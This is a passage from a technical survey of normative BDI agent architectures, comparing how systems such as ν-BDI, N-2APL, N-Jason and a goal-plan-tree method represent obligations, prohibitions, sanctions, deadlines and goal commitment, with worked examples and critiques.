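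| Evacuate to | Deploy from | Prohibition | Obligation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and deploys from area 4. Simulation matters here because the plan's first step activates the prohibition on using area 2, which is not yet in force when the agent chooses.

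The agent violates the prohibition if doing so is valuable enough. If evacuating to area 2 had a base utility of 3 because it is closest, the first two options would score 3 each, and the agent would adopt one of them. A designer who wants full compliance can set every base utility and f_w to 0 and discard any plan with a negative score. A less strict designer can cap the number of violations.

The formula gives every violation the same weight, so, like fixed rankings, it fails to distinguish trivial duties from serious ones. Meneguzzi and colleagues present the equal weights as a simplification, and a designer could give each norm its own weight.

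Rewarding fulfilment causes a less obvious problem. ν-BDI counts a prohibition as fulfilled if it expires without a violation, even if the agent's own plan brought it into force. In the winning option, isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, and the agent earns one point by avoiding area 2 until the emergency services make it safe again. A plan that evacuated the same people to area 3 and deployed the same services from area 4 without endangering area 2 would score only 1, for the obligation, so the agent would prefer the plan that endangered area 2 and then avoided it. Oren and colleagues restricted their preferences to prevent agents from seeking out threats in this way.

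Setting f_w to 0 removes this incentive but weakens positive duties, because ν-BDI records an obligation as violated only when it expires unfulfilled. If a bill is due on Friday and two plans both finish on Wednesday, the plan that pays the bill and the one that doesn't would score the same. It would be better to reward the agent only for fulfilling obligations that were already in force when it considered the plan, but the formula does not make this distinction.

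In ν-BDI, an obligation affects only how the agent ranks plans for an event already in its queue. It never becomes a goal, even when there is a reward for fulfilling it. The shopping agent that owes $35 would check whether bidding or writing its spending summary fulfilled the obligation, find that neither did, and choose between them on other grounds. The algorithm stores the active obligation among the agent's beliefs but posts no event that could trigger a plan to pay, and on Friday it records a violation.

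The authors also assume that actions always succeed and that the agent knows their effects. The designer must supply the utilities. The authors promise an empirical evaluation in the introduction and say in the conclusion that reasoning about norms took a reasonable amount of computation in tests on a hypothetical evacuation. However, they report no running times or other measurements, and they leave detailed analysis of the added complexity to future work.

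An agent can also build its plans from basic actions, so that it isn't limited to those in a library. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. Building a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks violates a prohibition and carries a penalty of 5, and failing to stop water distribution after detecting poison violates an obligation and carries a penalty of 10. If the agent could set up the camp only by building the shelter too early, it would still gain 13.

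This method gives no reward for fulfilling a norm, so the agent has no reason to create norms just to obey them. It also accepts a sequence of actions as a solution only if it achieves at least one of the agent's goals. Stopping the water supply and doing nothing else would not be a solution, however strong the obligation. As in ν-BDI, an obligation can influence how the agent pursues its goals but does not become a goal itself.

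### Turning each norm into a goal

Ranking plans by compliance cannot add a missing step. If a traveller's only plan for using the train leaves out buying a ticket, every version of that plan breaks the rule requiring one. Winikoff and colleagues want an agent that can add the step, knowingly break the rule, or change its mind about taking the train. None of the earlier systems they compare, including ν-BDI and the deadline-based languages N-2APL and N-Jason, has all three abilities. They also want their method to work in existing BDI languages without changes to the software that runs them.

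Each norm has five parts, in a format that Crawford and Ostrom introduced in 1995. In the ticket rule, passengers on public transport (the attributes) *must* (the deontic part) have a valid ticket (the aim) when riding (the condition) or pay a fine (the "or else").

The method uses a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan into its sub-goals and actions. In the example, the goal of going to work has four plans: walking, using a ride-sharing service, driving and taking public transport. The public transport plan consists of going to the station, boarding the train, waiting until it arrives and getting off. The designer then adds the norm in four steps.

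1. **Translate the norm into a goal with three plans.** For the ticket rule, one plan violates the norm by doing nothing, and another conforms by buying a ticket. The third also does nothing, and is for people to whom the norm does not apply. If a norm forbids an action, such as making phone calls on the train, the pattern changes. The conforming plan does nothing, and the other two make the call.
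2. **Link the agent's own plans to this goal.** For a "must" norm, the designer looks for the point where the norm's condition applies and the agent can still do what is required. If tickets are available online, the link can start from the public transport plan as a whole. If only the station sells them, the link has to start at a later point in that plan. For a "must not" norm, the designer replaces each occurrence of the forbidden action with a link to the norm's goal.
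3. **Describe the effects of each option.** These descriptions, called valuings, record properties such as speed and cost. The "or else" part of the norm supplies the description of the violating plan. The agent also adds the descriptions of the norm's plans to the plan that links to them, so public transport acquires the cost of either a ticket or an expected fine.
4. **Choose with preferences.** The designer states which descriptions the agent prefers to which. Whenever it has to select a plan, the agent considers those that are usable and excludes any plan to which it prefers another. If several remain, the BDI language makes the choice in its normal way.

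The goal in step 1 is only to deal with the norm, so the agent achieves it by running any of the three plans, including the one that breaks the rule. The agent also compares only the options that the norm affects, so the norm doesn't have to compete with a whole class of desires, as it would in BOID.

The preferences must not form cycles, and no description can be preferred to itself. They need not rank every pair of options or reduce them to numbers. This gives the designer more freedom than ν-BDI's utilities do, but the designer still has to decide what matters and write it down.

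### The train ticket

Winikoff and colleagues programmed this example in Jason, a widely used BDI language. Their agent prefers faster transport and, between options of equal speed, cheaper transport. If it values sustainability, it treats a sustainable option as one step faster. Public transport, which has medium speed, then counts as equal to driving in speed.

On a relative scale, walking costs 0, driving 2, ride-sharing 3, a ticket 1 and the expected fine 1.5. The expected fine is an estimate that reflects both the amount and the chance of getting caught, but it is not their product, because people tend not to reason that way. Since ticket money supports a public service, the agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how it regards such spending. A factor below 1 means it values contributing, so the ticket seems cheaper.

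An agent that doesn't value sustainability never faces the ticket question. If work is too far to walk, it drives if it has a car and otherwise uses ride-sharing, because both are faster than the train. For an agent that does value sustainability, the outcome depends on the costs:

| Factor | Ticket after adjustment | Expected fine | Driving | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | no car | takes the train and buys a ticket |
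| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | no car | takes the train without a ticket |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | cheaper than 1 | drives |

In the first row, the norm adds a step to the plan. In the second, the agent compares the consequences and chooses to travel without a ticket. Before the designer added the norm, it would have done so without knowing that this broke a rule. In the third, the norm changes the choice of transport. Without the norm, public transport has no cost in the model, so the agent would take the train whenever driving cost anything. Once the agent counts the ticket and the fine, driving can be cheaper than either.

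The norm alone does not produce the third result, because driving normally costs 2. At a factor of 1, an agent with a car would still buy a ticket and take the train. Winikoff and colleagues also had to lower the cost of driving.

Compliance is also easier than the two factors might suggest, because the agent buys a ticket whenever the factor is below 1.5. Even an agent with a factor of 1, which sees no special value in supporting public transport, complies. An agent breaks the rule only if it resents such spending enough to count a ticket as more than one and a half times its price. The description of the violating plan mentions loss of reputation, but the preferences depend only on speed and cost, so reputation does not affect these results.

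The authors give several modifications to show that the method is flexible. Changing the definition of a paying passenger lets young children, and off-peak passengers aged 65 or over, travel free. Concession tickets, which require a card as proof of entitlement, need a new norm with its own goal. That goal has four plans instead of three because passengers can break the rule in two ways, by travelling without a ticket or by travelling on a concession ticket without the card.

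Another modification covers a failed plan. The agent may work from home, subject to norms such as a limit of three days a week. It prefers to work at home but goes to the office if doing so would break one of these norms. If the trip fails and the agent is running late for a meeting, it works from home and breaks the norm, because being on time now matters more. ν-BDI would not predict this change when simulating the trip, because it assumes that actions succeed.

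These modifications leave most of the existing code alone, which supports Winikoff and colleagues' claim that norms are easy to add. But the modifications all belong to one small commuting scenario, and all the norms concern decisions that were already in the tree. Winikoff and colleagues did not measure how much the method slows an agent down. They propose testing this in a larger system and suggest a simulation of the COVID crisis in which agents follow or violate norms. The slowdown could be noticeable when a goal has many usable plans, because the agent may have to compare each plan with every other.

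Prohibitions on states are harder to obey than prohibitions on actions. To obey "you must not be on the train without a ticket", the agent has to know before it acts whether a course of action will lead to that state, and BDI languages do not normally look ahead. The authors suggest prohibiting the action that leads to the state instead, as in "if you have no ticket, you must not board". They accept that this is not equivalent in theory but say that it often works. It can fail if the agent can reach the forbidden state another way, such as by losing its ticket after boarding. ν-BDI looks ahead by simulation, but this requires the designer to specify the effects of every action.

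The method also requires the designer to know the norms beforehand. If a norm were added while the agent was running, the agent would have to acquire new plans, as Meneguzzi and Luck's agents did in 2009.

### Duties that begin outside the agent's plans

Every link in the 2026 method starts from a plan the agent already has. This is enough for the ticket rule, which applies only because the agent has chosen to travel by train. It would also work for the $35 debt, because the designer could put a link in the plan for ordering a book.

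Other positive duties do not depend on anything the agent chose to do. Suppose a norm requires any passenger who sees someone collapse to call the guard. The designer can complete the first step by creating a goal with plans for ignoring the norm, for calling the guard, and for doing nothing if the norm does not apply. The second step fails because the tree has no point where the condition holds, since no plan for going to work includes somebody collapsing. Nothing ever posts the goal, so if someone collapses, the agent violates the norm unknowingly, which the method was supposed to prevent.

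The designer could link every plan to the norm, but then the agent would check for a collapse only when it reached one of those links, and not at all when it was idle. A better solution is the one Dignum, Morley and colleagues used in their earlier design, in which an event triggers the agent's response to an obligation. In a language such as Jason, a new belief is already an event, so one extra plan is enough:

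```
+collapsed(Person) <- !norm_call_guard(Person).
```

When the agent comes to believe that someone has collapsed, this plan posts the norm's goal. The agent then compares the descriptions of the three plans, as it does for the ticket. The rest of the method needs no change, so its restriction to the agent's own plans comes from a gap in the procedure for placing links, not from a limit of goal-plan trees. Winikoff and colleagues do not discuss this case.

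The extra plan does not solve the problem of comparing the duty with whatever the agent is doing at the time. In the train example, conforming always costs the price of a ticket, but the harm done by stopping to call the guard varies. It is close to nothing if the agent is reading the news, but could be serious if it is giving another passenger first aid. A fixed description of the conforming plan cannot include this harm, so the designer would have to calculate it from the agent's current intentions and decide which of them to suspend. The ticket link avoids this problem because the designer knows in advance that it interrupts the goal of going to work.

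The other architectures can partly handle an outside event. In ν-BDI, outside information can activate an obligation, but the agent only re-ranks its existing options. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, one of the agent's own actions activates each norm, so the earthquake matters only through an action called detecting a shock. The 2009 system comes closer, because when an obligation comes into force, the agent adds a plan for it.

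### Sanctions as separate rules

Yan and colleagues' 2024 architecture also responds to obligations from outside the agent. It extends the BDI agents of JaCaMo, a platform that combines Jason with tools for modelling organisations and environments. An engine inside each agent reads the agent's norms and beliefs and determines which norms are active. When a norm becomes active, the engine adds an obligation to the agent's beliefs, and this new belief can trigger a plan. The condition that activates a norm can be any fact, including one about another agent.

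The architecture is mainly meant to let agents sanction each other. In ν-BDI a sanction is a number that reduces a plan's utility, and in the 2026 method it is part of the description of the violating plan. Yan and colleagues instead write sanctions as separate rules in NPL(s), an extension of the Normative Programming Language. A norm specifies which sanction rules to check when an agent fulfils an obligation, fails to fulfil it, or no longer has it. Each rule can have its own condition, and several norms can use the same rule.

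Their example involves two agents, Alice and Bob. When a certain value exceeds 5, Alice has three seconds to bring about a required state. If she fails, the engine checks a sanction rule that imposes a fine unless she is in an emergency. The fine is only a fact in the agent's beliefs, so it has no effect on Alice until some agent or part of the environment acts on it. A second norm therefore gives Bob two seconds to apply the fine. If he does not, another rule sanctions him with removal from the system.

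Winikoff and colleagues describe the same chain in general terms. A norm's "or else" is usually another norm, and the chain ends with a punishment that can be forced on the violator. Bob's removal is such a punishment only if the environment carries it out, as Yan and colleagues assume it does.

Separating the sanction from the norm makes exceptions easier to express. During an emergency, Alice still violates the obligation, but she isn't fined. If the designer wrote the exception into the norm instead, there would be no violation to record.

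Yan and colleagues applied the architecture to *myJoghurt*, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as yoghurt and milk. A plant agent assigns orders to unit agents, each of which runs a filling station. Valve agents decide how long to keep a valve open by estimating how fast the liquid flows. The flow rate depends on the type of liquid and on whether residue has clogged the valve, and a bad estimate causes the bottle to be overfilled or underfilled.

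After each bottle, the unit agent compares the filling level with the permitted range and updates its record of the valve agent's performance. If that record falls below a threshold, the unit agent tells the valve agent to adjust its estimate. After three violations in a row, it orders the valve to clean itself. The plant agent can similarly lower its assessment of a unit agent. After five violations in a row, it can stop sending orders to that unit or request a manual repair.

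Most of these sanctions correct a fault, and none gives the valve agent a reason to do better. The valve agent only carries out sanctions, which the authors assume agents do obediently. It does not detect violations or decide what follows from them. The case therefore does not test whether the prospect of a sanction would lead an agent to fulfil an obligation it would otherwise neglect, as the expected fine does in the train example.

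The system is implemented in JaCaMo and its code is published, but the paper reports no figures on how accurately the bottles were filled with or without sanctions. The design omits two of the five functions in the enforcement model that inspired it: checking whether sanctions work and revising the norms if they don't. Trials in the physical plant are future work.

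## Deadlines, sanctions and the choice of which obligations to drop

ν-BDI and the 2026 goal-plan-tree method help an agent choose among plans. Neither helps an agent that has a suitable plan for every goal but too little time to carry them all out. That agent has to drop something, and it may have to drop an obligation. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, designed the programming language N-2APL for this case. It extends 2APL, an existing language for BDI agents, with deadlines, sanctions and the time that each plan takes.

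The main example is a researcher who has agreed to review papers for a conference and will be blacklisted if the reviews are late. The researcher may still default if a more important goal with an earlier deadline comes up, such as dealing with a family emergency.

### From obligation to goal

In N-2APL, an organisation outside the agent issues the norms. It represents an obligation as

⟨c, O(ι, o), d, s⟩

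If condition c holds, agent ι must bring about state o before deadline d, or the organisation will impose sanction s. In the example, c is that the conference is collecting reviews and has assigned ι a paper, o is that the review has been submitted, d is the start of the notification phase, and s is the blacklisting. When c becomes true, the organisation sends the agent an event containing o, d and s.

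The agent then adds o to its goals, with d as the deadline. Its own goals have the same form, and their deadline is infinite if the programmer gives none. To pursue any goal, the agent needs a planning rule of the form

κ ← β | π : t

which means "to achieve κ, if you believe β, run plan π, which takes time t". If no rule fits, the obligation remains a goal without a plan.

The programmer ranks personal goals and obligations in a single order, goals by how important it is to achieve them and obligations by how important it is to avoid their sanctions. Alechina and colleagues do not assume that the agent wants the obliged state itself. A researcher, for example, writes a review to stay off the blacklist. If the agent hardly minds a sanction, the obligation ranks near the bottom, and the agent fulfils it only if time remains.

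The programmer can make the agent social or selfish, as in BOID, or mix the two by ranking obligations and goals together in order of importance.

A prohibition has a similar form, ⟨c, F(ι, p), d, s⟩, where p is the state to avoid. The agent incurs the sanction at every violation. For example, a conference with an eight-page limit rejects each longer paper that the agent submits. The agent stores prohibitions rather than adopting them as goals, and compares them with the listed effects of its plans. It drops a plan that would break a prohibition ranked above the plan's goal. Only the highest-ranked prohibition that a plan would break counts, so the agent will break ten minor prohibitions for a goal that outranks each of them.

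### A schedule with too little time

Some plans need the agent's undivided attention, and N-2APL calls these atomic. The researcher cannot review two papers at once, but can eat a sandwich on a train while reviewing one. A plan that is not atomic runs alongside the others, so the agent only checks that it can finish by its own deadline. Atomic plans compete for time, and the agent schedules them as follows:

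1. It sorts its plans by priority, highest first.
2. It takes the next plan and inserts it into the schedule in order of deadline, earliest first.
3. It checks that every plan in the schedule would still meet its deadline, and that the new plan breaks no higher-ranked prohibition.
4. If the plan passes, the agent keeps it. Otherwise it drops it. Either way, it returns to step 2 until no plans are left.

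In step 2, the agent only needs to try the plans in order of deadline, because if atomic plans can all meet their deadlines in some order, they can also do so in deadline order. This is a standard result in scheduling theory. The agent repeats the procedure each time it generates a plan, so an important new task can displace a plan that is already running.

Suppose the researcher has three atomic tasks:

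| Task | Time needed | Deadline | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with a family emergency | 3 hours | hour 4 | highest |
| Review a paper (obligation) | 4 hours | hour 8 | middle |
| Prepare slides for a talk | 2 hours | hour 6 | lowest |

The tasks take nine hours, and the last deadline is at hour 8. The agent schedules the emergency from hour 0 to hour 3 and the review from hour 3 to hour 7. The slides have an earlier deadline than the review, so the agent tries putting them before it, from hour 3 to hour 5. The slides would be ready in time, but the review would finish at hour 9, an hour late, so the agent drops the slides.

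If the researcher is selfish and ranks the slides above the review, the agent schedules the emergency from hour 0 to hour 3 and the slides from hour 3 to hour 5. The review would again finish at hour 9, but the agent now drops it and accepts the blacklisting. The timetable is the same in both cases, so only the ranking determines which task the agent drops.

The example also shows a mistake in the published pseudocode. When the procedure tests the slides, it moves the start of the review from hour 3 to hour 5, and it doesn't move the review back after rejecting the slides. An agent that followed the pseudocode literally would drop the slides and still deliver the review late. The proof assumes that a rejected plan leaves the schedule unchanged, so an implementation needs to restore the old start times after a rejection.

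### Why many small tasks never outweigh a large one

Suppose the researcher has 300 one-minute errands instead of the slides, each due at hour 8 and ranked below the review. After the emergency, five hours remain, enough for either all the errands, or the review and 60 errands. The agent writes the review and drops 240 errands, because it schedules the review before considering any errand and never adds the errands' priorities together.

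Alechina and colleagues chose this kind of ranking, an ordinal scale, partly because sanctions are hard to measure. The researcher may know that a late review for AAMAS, a major conference on software agents, does more damage than a late review for an informal workshop, without knowing whether it does as much damage as two late workshop reviews. But the procedure treats one late AAMAS review as worse than any number of late workshop reviews, which is much more than the researcher knows.

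The other reason is computational. Alechina and colleagues call an agent *perfectly norm-aware rational* if it always commits to an optimal set of plans. If priorities are numbers, the optimal set is the one with the largest total priority. When all the deadlines coincide, finding this set is the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack in a bag of limited size to carry the most value. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

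They therefore settle for a weaker standard, which they call being *norm-aware rational*. The agent's chosen plans only have to form what they call a preference-maximal set. All the plans in such a set can meet their deadlines, and at least one of the following is true of every plan left out:

- It could not meet its deadline even on its own.
- It does not fit with plans in the set that rank at least as high.
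- It would break a prohibition that ranks at least as high.

Alechina and colleagues prove that N-2APL's procedure always produces such a set, in time that grows with the square of the number of plans.

When obligations have equal priority, a preference-maximal set can violate more of them than an optimal set does. Suppose three reviews rank equally and are all due in four hours. One takes four hours, and the others take two hours each. The optimal choice is to write the two short reviews, which violates one obligation. But the long review alone is also a preference-maximal set, because neither short review fits beside it. If the agent considers the long review first, it violates two obligations.

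N-2APL's definition of rationality is also looser about prohibitions than its procedure. The definition restricts only what the agent may leave out, so a set of plans can qualify even if it includes one that breaks a prohibition more serious than the plan's goal. The procedure rejects such plans.

### When the assumptions fail

N-2APL assumes that the programmer knows how long each plan takes and that this time never varies. Suppose the review in the three-task example takes six hours instead of the estimated four. The agent drops the slides to make room for the review, starts it at hour 3 and is still working at hour 8. It has now lost both the slides and its good standing with the conference. The definitions don't specify what the agent should do at hour 7, when the estimated time runs out, because they assume that every plan finishes within its estimate.

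The programmer must also supply the priorities, which are assumed to be fixed. Fixed priorities do not suit sanctions that do not accumulate. A researcher who is already on the blacklist loses nothing more by missing a second review, but the agent still gives that review the same priority as the first.

N-2APL agents must also know in advance every effect of a plan that could break a prohibition. Dybalova, who programmed such agents for her doctoral thesis, *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives* (2017), found this difficult in practice. An agent may start a procedure without knowing that its last step will break a prohibition.

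N-2APL also keeps the calculation fast by not letting prohibitions expire. If they could, an agent might wait for a ban to end before starting a plan, which would give the plan an earliest start time as well as a deadline. Scheduling tasks with both is NP-complete, even approximately. N-2APL therefore cannot represent a ban on phone calls that ends at noon, and an agent would have to treat afternoon calls as forbidden too.

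A plan must also be either entirely atomic or entirely non-atomic, so one step cannot require undivided attention unless the whole plan does. The agent must also be able to carry out external actions in parallel, or the time a plan takes would depend on what else the agent was doing. Alechina and colleagues prove that if a designer relaxes either restriction, the agent loses its guarantee of rationality or its deliberation becomes intractable.

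### Norms the programmer did not foresee

An N-2APL agent can rank an obligation only if its programmer has ranked the sanction, and can pursue the obligation only if some rule matches the obliged state. Lee, Padget and colleagues (2014), in *Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents*, address norms that an agent first encounters while running. Their system, N-Jason, extends the BDI language Jason and lets the programmer attach deadlines and priorities to events, and durations to plans.

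Suppose a shopping agent joins a new market that obliges buyers to confirm each delivery within a day. Its programmer had never heard of this rule, but wrote a plan for confirming deliveries when the owner asks. N-Jason handles the obligation in four steps:

1. It extracts the required act, the deadline and the priority from the message announcing the norm.
2. It searches the plan library for plans that respond to a goal of performing that act.
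3. If it finds any, it adds the obligation to the agent's events as a new goal.
4. It chooses a plan that is usable in the present situation and schedules it with the agent's other intentions.

This resembles the one-line plan of Dignum, Morley and colleagues, which had the agent achieve whatever an obligation required. N-Jason builds that step into the interpreter and first checks that the agent has a relevant plan. If the plan library has no plan for confirming deliveries, N-Jason never adds the obligation to the agent's events, so the agent violates it without considering it.

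The priority comes with the norm and normally reflects how serious a violation would be. This lets the agent rank a sanction it has never seen. But it also gives the issuer control over the ranking, and a market that gave every minor rule the highest priority could keep the agent from pursuing its other goals. Lee and colleagues do not discuss this, though they note that the agent's behaviour may surprise its programmer.

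N-Jason schedules intentions much as N-2APL does, but treats prohibitions differently in two ways. If an intention and a prohibition have equal priority, N-Jason drops the intention, whereas N-2APL's procedure keeps it. N-Jason also compares the forbidden event with the intention instead of with the effects of the plan, so the algorithm as written would not detect a forbidden act that is only one step in a larger plan.

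The 2014 paper is a two-page abstract and reports no experiments. It covers only norms about events, such as confirming a delivery, and leaves norms about states to later work. Lee and colleagues also plan to have the agent detect the violations that result when its scheduler drops an obligation.

### Adding up goals and penalties

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* takes the opposite approach to N-2APL's ranking. Its earthquake-response agent, which weighs goals and penalties as numbers, knows how long each action takes and can carry out some of them at the same time. It chooses the plan with the highest utility:

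utility = total value of the goals achieved − total penalties for the norms violated

Several small tasks can now together outweigh a large one. Suppose the late review carries a penalty of 10, and the researcher has five one-hour errands worth 3 each. Writing the review leaves time for one errand, which gives a utility of 3. Skipping it leaves time for all five, which gives 15 − 10 = 5, so the agent skips the review. If the errands were worth 2 each, writing the review would give 2 and skipping it would give 10 − 10 = 0, so the agent would write it.

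The 2017 paper presents this as an advance on earlier systems, including N-2APL, and describes the agents in those systems as mostly inclined to comply. It argues that an agent may do better by breaking a norm that conflicts with an important goal. N-2APL agents also break norms for that reason. The differences are that the 2017 agent can add up several small considerations and that it creates its own plans.

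The model lets a designer decide whether an agent meets an obligation by starting the required action before the deadline or only by finishing it in time. An obligation to stop distributing poisoned water could count as met as soon as the agent begins, whereas an obligation to block a road is met only when the road is closed. Prohibitions can expire, but goals have no deadlines of their own, and the agent only has to achieve them before the plan ends.

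The implementation uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver finds the solutions. The paper proves that the program finds every valid plan and no invalid ones. It tests the program on the earthquake scenario, with a limit of 13 time units, and compares three plans:

| Plan | Goals achieved | Penalties | Utility |
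|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hospital (25) | none | 25 |
| 2 | hospital (25), survivors' camp (18) | 5 + 5 | 33 |
| 3 | hospital (25), survivors' camp (18) | none | 43 |

After the first shock, building a shelter is banned for three time units. Evacuating and securing the area takes eight, so the ban expires before building can start. In the second plan, the agent incurs two penalties because it detects further shocks shortly before it builds. The third plan avoids this and is optimal. An N-2APL agent could not benefit from the expiry, because its prohibitions are permanent.

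These results depend on a difference between the written scenario and the program. In the written scenario, the agent cannot build a shelter once it has detected a shock. But it must detect a shock before it can evacuate the area, and none of its actions can undo the detection. The camp is therefore impossible, and the best plan is worth 25. The program finds the other two plans because it omits this condition on building.

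The test covers one small case, in which the program chooses correctly among a few plans. The paper gives no running times, and a user currently has to find a suitable maximum plan length by trial and error. The paper also leaves out replanning, so the program does not handle a plan that fails halfway or a new obligation that arrives during execution.

### Connecting the agent to an organisation

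The 2012 paper on N-2APL simply assumed that an organisation would send the agent its norms. Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, supplied the organisation and what they believe was the first implementation of N-2APL. They wrote the organisation's norms in 2OPL, a language for that purpose. The organisation and the agents communicate through a tuple space, a shared store in which programs leave records and ask for notice of new ones:

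1. An agent acts, and a record of the result goes into the store.
2. The organisation reads the record. If it satisfies the condition of a norm, the organisation writes an obligation or prohibition addressed to a particular agent.
3. The store notifies that agent, which adds the obligation to its goals and revises its schedule.
4. At the deadline, the organisation checks whether the required state holds, and applies the sanction if it does not.

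Dybalova and colleagues demonstrated the system with GeoSense, a game in which pursuers hunt for a virtual truck carrying radioactive waste. If a coordinator places a virtual coin on the map, a pursuer must take a radiation reading there within 15 seconds or lose 300 points. Software agents played all the roles, which people normally play.

The truck's program ranks avoiding a sanction among its other goals, and in this implementation a lower number means a higher priority. Reaching a certain position has priority 3, avoiding the 500-point penalty for entering a forbidden area has priority 4, and dropping part of the load has priority 5. The truck will therefore cross the forbidden area to reach its position, but not to drop part of its load. The paper describes how the game works in the new system but does not measure how well the agents played.

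### People and agents under the same norms

In her thesis, Dybalova extended the system to group obligations, which a coordinator divides into individual ones. If the group fails, the organisation divides the sanction among the members who did not do their part, so an agent bears the whole sanction only if it was the only one to fail.

This complicates the ranking, because the agent needs to know the size of a sanction to rank the obligation. An optimistic agent would expect everyone else to fail too, and would give its own task a low priority. Dybalova's agents are pessimistic and always assume the full penalty, which she notes makes them reliable team members.

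She tested the system with people in Colored Trails, a computer game on a board of coloured tiles. Players need a chip of the right colour to move onto a tile, and can ask each other for chips. Teams of four, made up of people and software agents, had to surround a target tile. A coordinator, who could be a person or an agent, assigned each player a position as an obligation. Some coordinators could also require or forbid the use of tiles of a certain colour. Players lost points for breaking a norm.

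In the first study, 20 participants played in pairs with two software agents, and the teams reached their goal in 42.5% of games. In the second, five people who had already played the game each joined three software agents, and their teams succeeded in 53.33% of games. The second study also removed two prohibitions and gave players more setup time, so the improvement could have several causes.

Dybalova concludes that norms can coordinate mixed teams. Teams sometimes succeeded under norms, but she ran no games without norms for comparison. System errors also affected both studies. Some software agents stopped moving, and some deadlines had passed before a game began.

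Most participants paid little attention to the size of the penalties, and they were reluctant to break any norm, even for the good of the team. Some games obliged a player to finish on a white tile while forbidding white tiles. An N-2APL agent resolves this conflict by comparing the two sanctions and accepting the lesser one, but the participants complained about the conflict and did not see comparing the penalties as a solution. They also found the ticking clock stressful, and many suggested using colour to show which penalties were severe and which deadlines were close.

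## When an obligation stops being a goal, and whether it stays bounded

An N-2APL agent drops a review when its schedule has no room for it, but there are other reasons to stop pursuing an obligation. The shopping agent that owes a seller $35 must also stop once the seller has the money, and it needs a rule for when the seller's account no longer exists. Stopping too early leaves the seller unpaid, while an agent with no stopping rule may pay twice or keep sending transfers to a closed account.

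### Five ways a goal can end

| How the goal ends | In the case of the debt | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | The seller has the money | Evidence of the result, such as a bank confirmation |
| Believed impossible | The seller's account no longer exists | A way to conclude that no plan will work |
| Expired | Friday passes | A clock, and a deadline attached to the goal |
| Overridden | A more important bill takes the last of the money | A priority order |
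| No longer motivated | The seller cancels the debt | A record of why it adopted the goal |

All five depend on what the agent believes. If the bank confirms a transfer and later returns it, the agent will already have dropped the goal, even though the seller is still unpaid.

Even the first ending is unreliable in several BDI languages, because they treat a goal as an event that triggers a plan. The goal then ends when the plan finishes, whether or not the plan worked. To check for success, the agent has to store the state it wants separately from the plan for reaching it.

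The programmer also has to describe that state carefully. Dignum and colleagues note that if a desire to perform an activity counts as satisfied whenever the activity has occurred in the past, then satisfying it once satisfies it forever. A goal of "having paid the seller" would have the same fault, since last month's payment would satisfy it even if this month's bill were unpaid. They suggest that a precise account may need explicit times. For a debt, it is enough for the goal to name the invoice.

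An agent can delete a goal that loses a conflict, or keep it inactive and take it up again when the conflict disappears. The choice matters for obligations, because the seller still expects to be paid after another bill has taken priority.

### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, described how an agent is committed to its goals by stating the conditions under which it can drop them. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly revised version of the definition. An agent x has p as a persistent goal, relative to a reason q, if three things hold:

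- x believes that p is false.
- x has the goal that p will be true at some point.
- x keeps that goal until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

In symbols, with ◇ for "at some point" and □ for "from now on", this is:

PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p))

Without the condition q, only success or impossibility can end the goal. Cohen and Levesque call such an agent fanatically committed. It would keep trying to pay a seller who had cancelled the debt.

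When the goal comes from an obligation, q determines which motive the agent acts on. If q is "I owe the seller money", the agent drops the goal when the seller cancels the debt. If q is "the seller will penalise me for not paying", the agent also drops it when the seller loses the power to penalise it, even though the debt remains. N-2APL ranks obligations by their sanctions, which is closer to the second version.

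A larger goal can also serve as q. Suppose the agent has the goal of sending a transfer because it wants the seller paid. If the agent's owner then pays the seller in cash, the agent no longer has a reason to send the transfer and can drop that goal.

Levesque and colleagues mention in a footnote about shared goals that q can include an expiry date. The definition does not cover overriding, but they suggest in another footnote that a better version would have priorities that change over time and would let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one.

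### Three degrees of commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated commitment as a choice for the designer and defined three strategies. A **blindly committed** agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A **single-minded** agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes success is possible. An **open-minded** agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or the intention is no longer one of its goals.

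Their logic pictures the future as a tree of branching paths. Write A for "on every path", E for "on some path" and U for "until". The single-minded strategy is then:

INTEND(A◇φ) → A(INTEND(A◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(E◇φ)))

The blind version omits ¬BEL(E◇φ), and the open-minded version replaces it with ¬GOAL(E◇φ).

| What the agent learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller has the money | stops | stops | stops |
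| The seller's account has closed and there is no other way to pay | continues | stops | stops if it drops the goal |
| The seller has cancelled the debt | continues | continues | stops if it drops the goal |

Rao and Georgeff say that a single-minded agent whose beliefs are always true corresponds to Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent. But the two definitions differ when the agent is uncertain. Suppose the agent does not know whether the seller's account still exists. A single-minded agent may drop the goal because it does not believe that payment is possible, but a fanatical agent must keep it because it does not believe that payment is impossible either.

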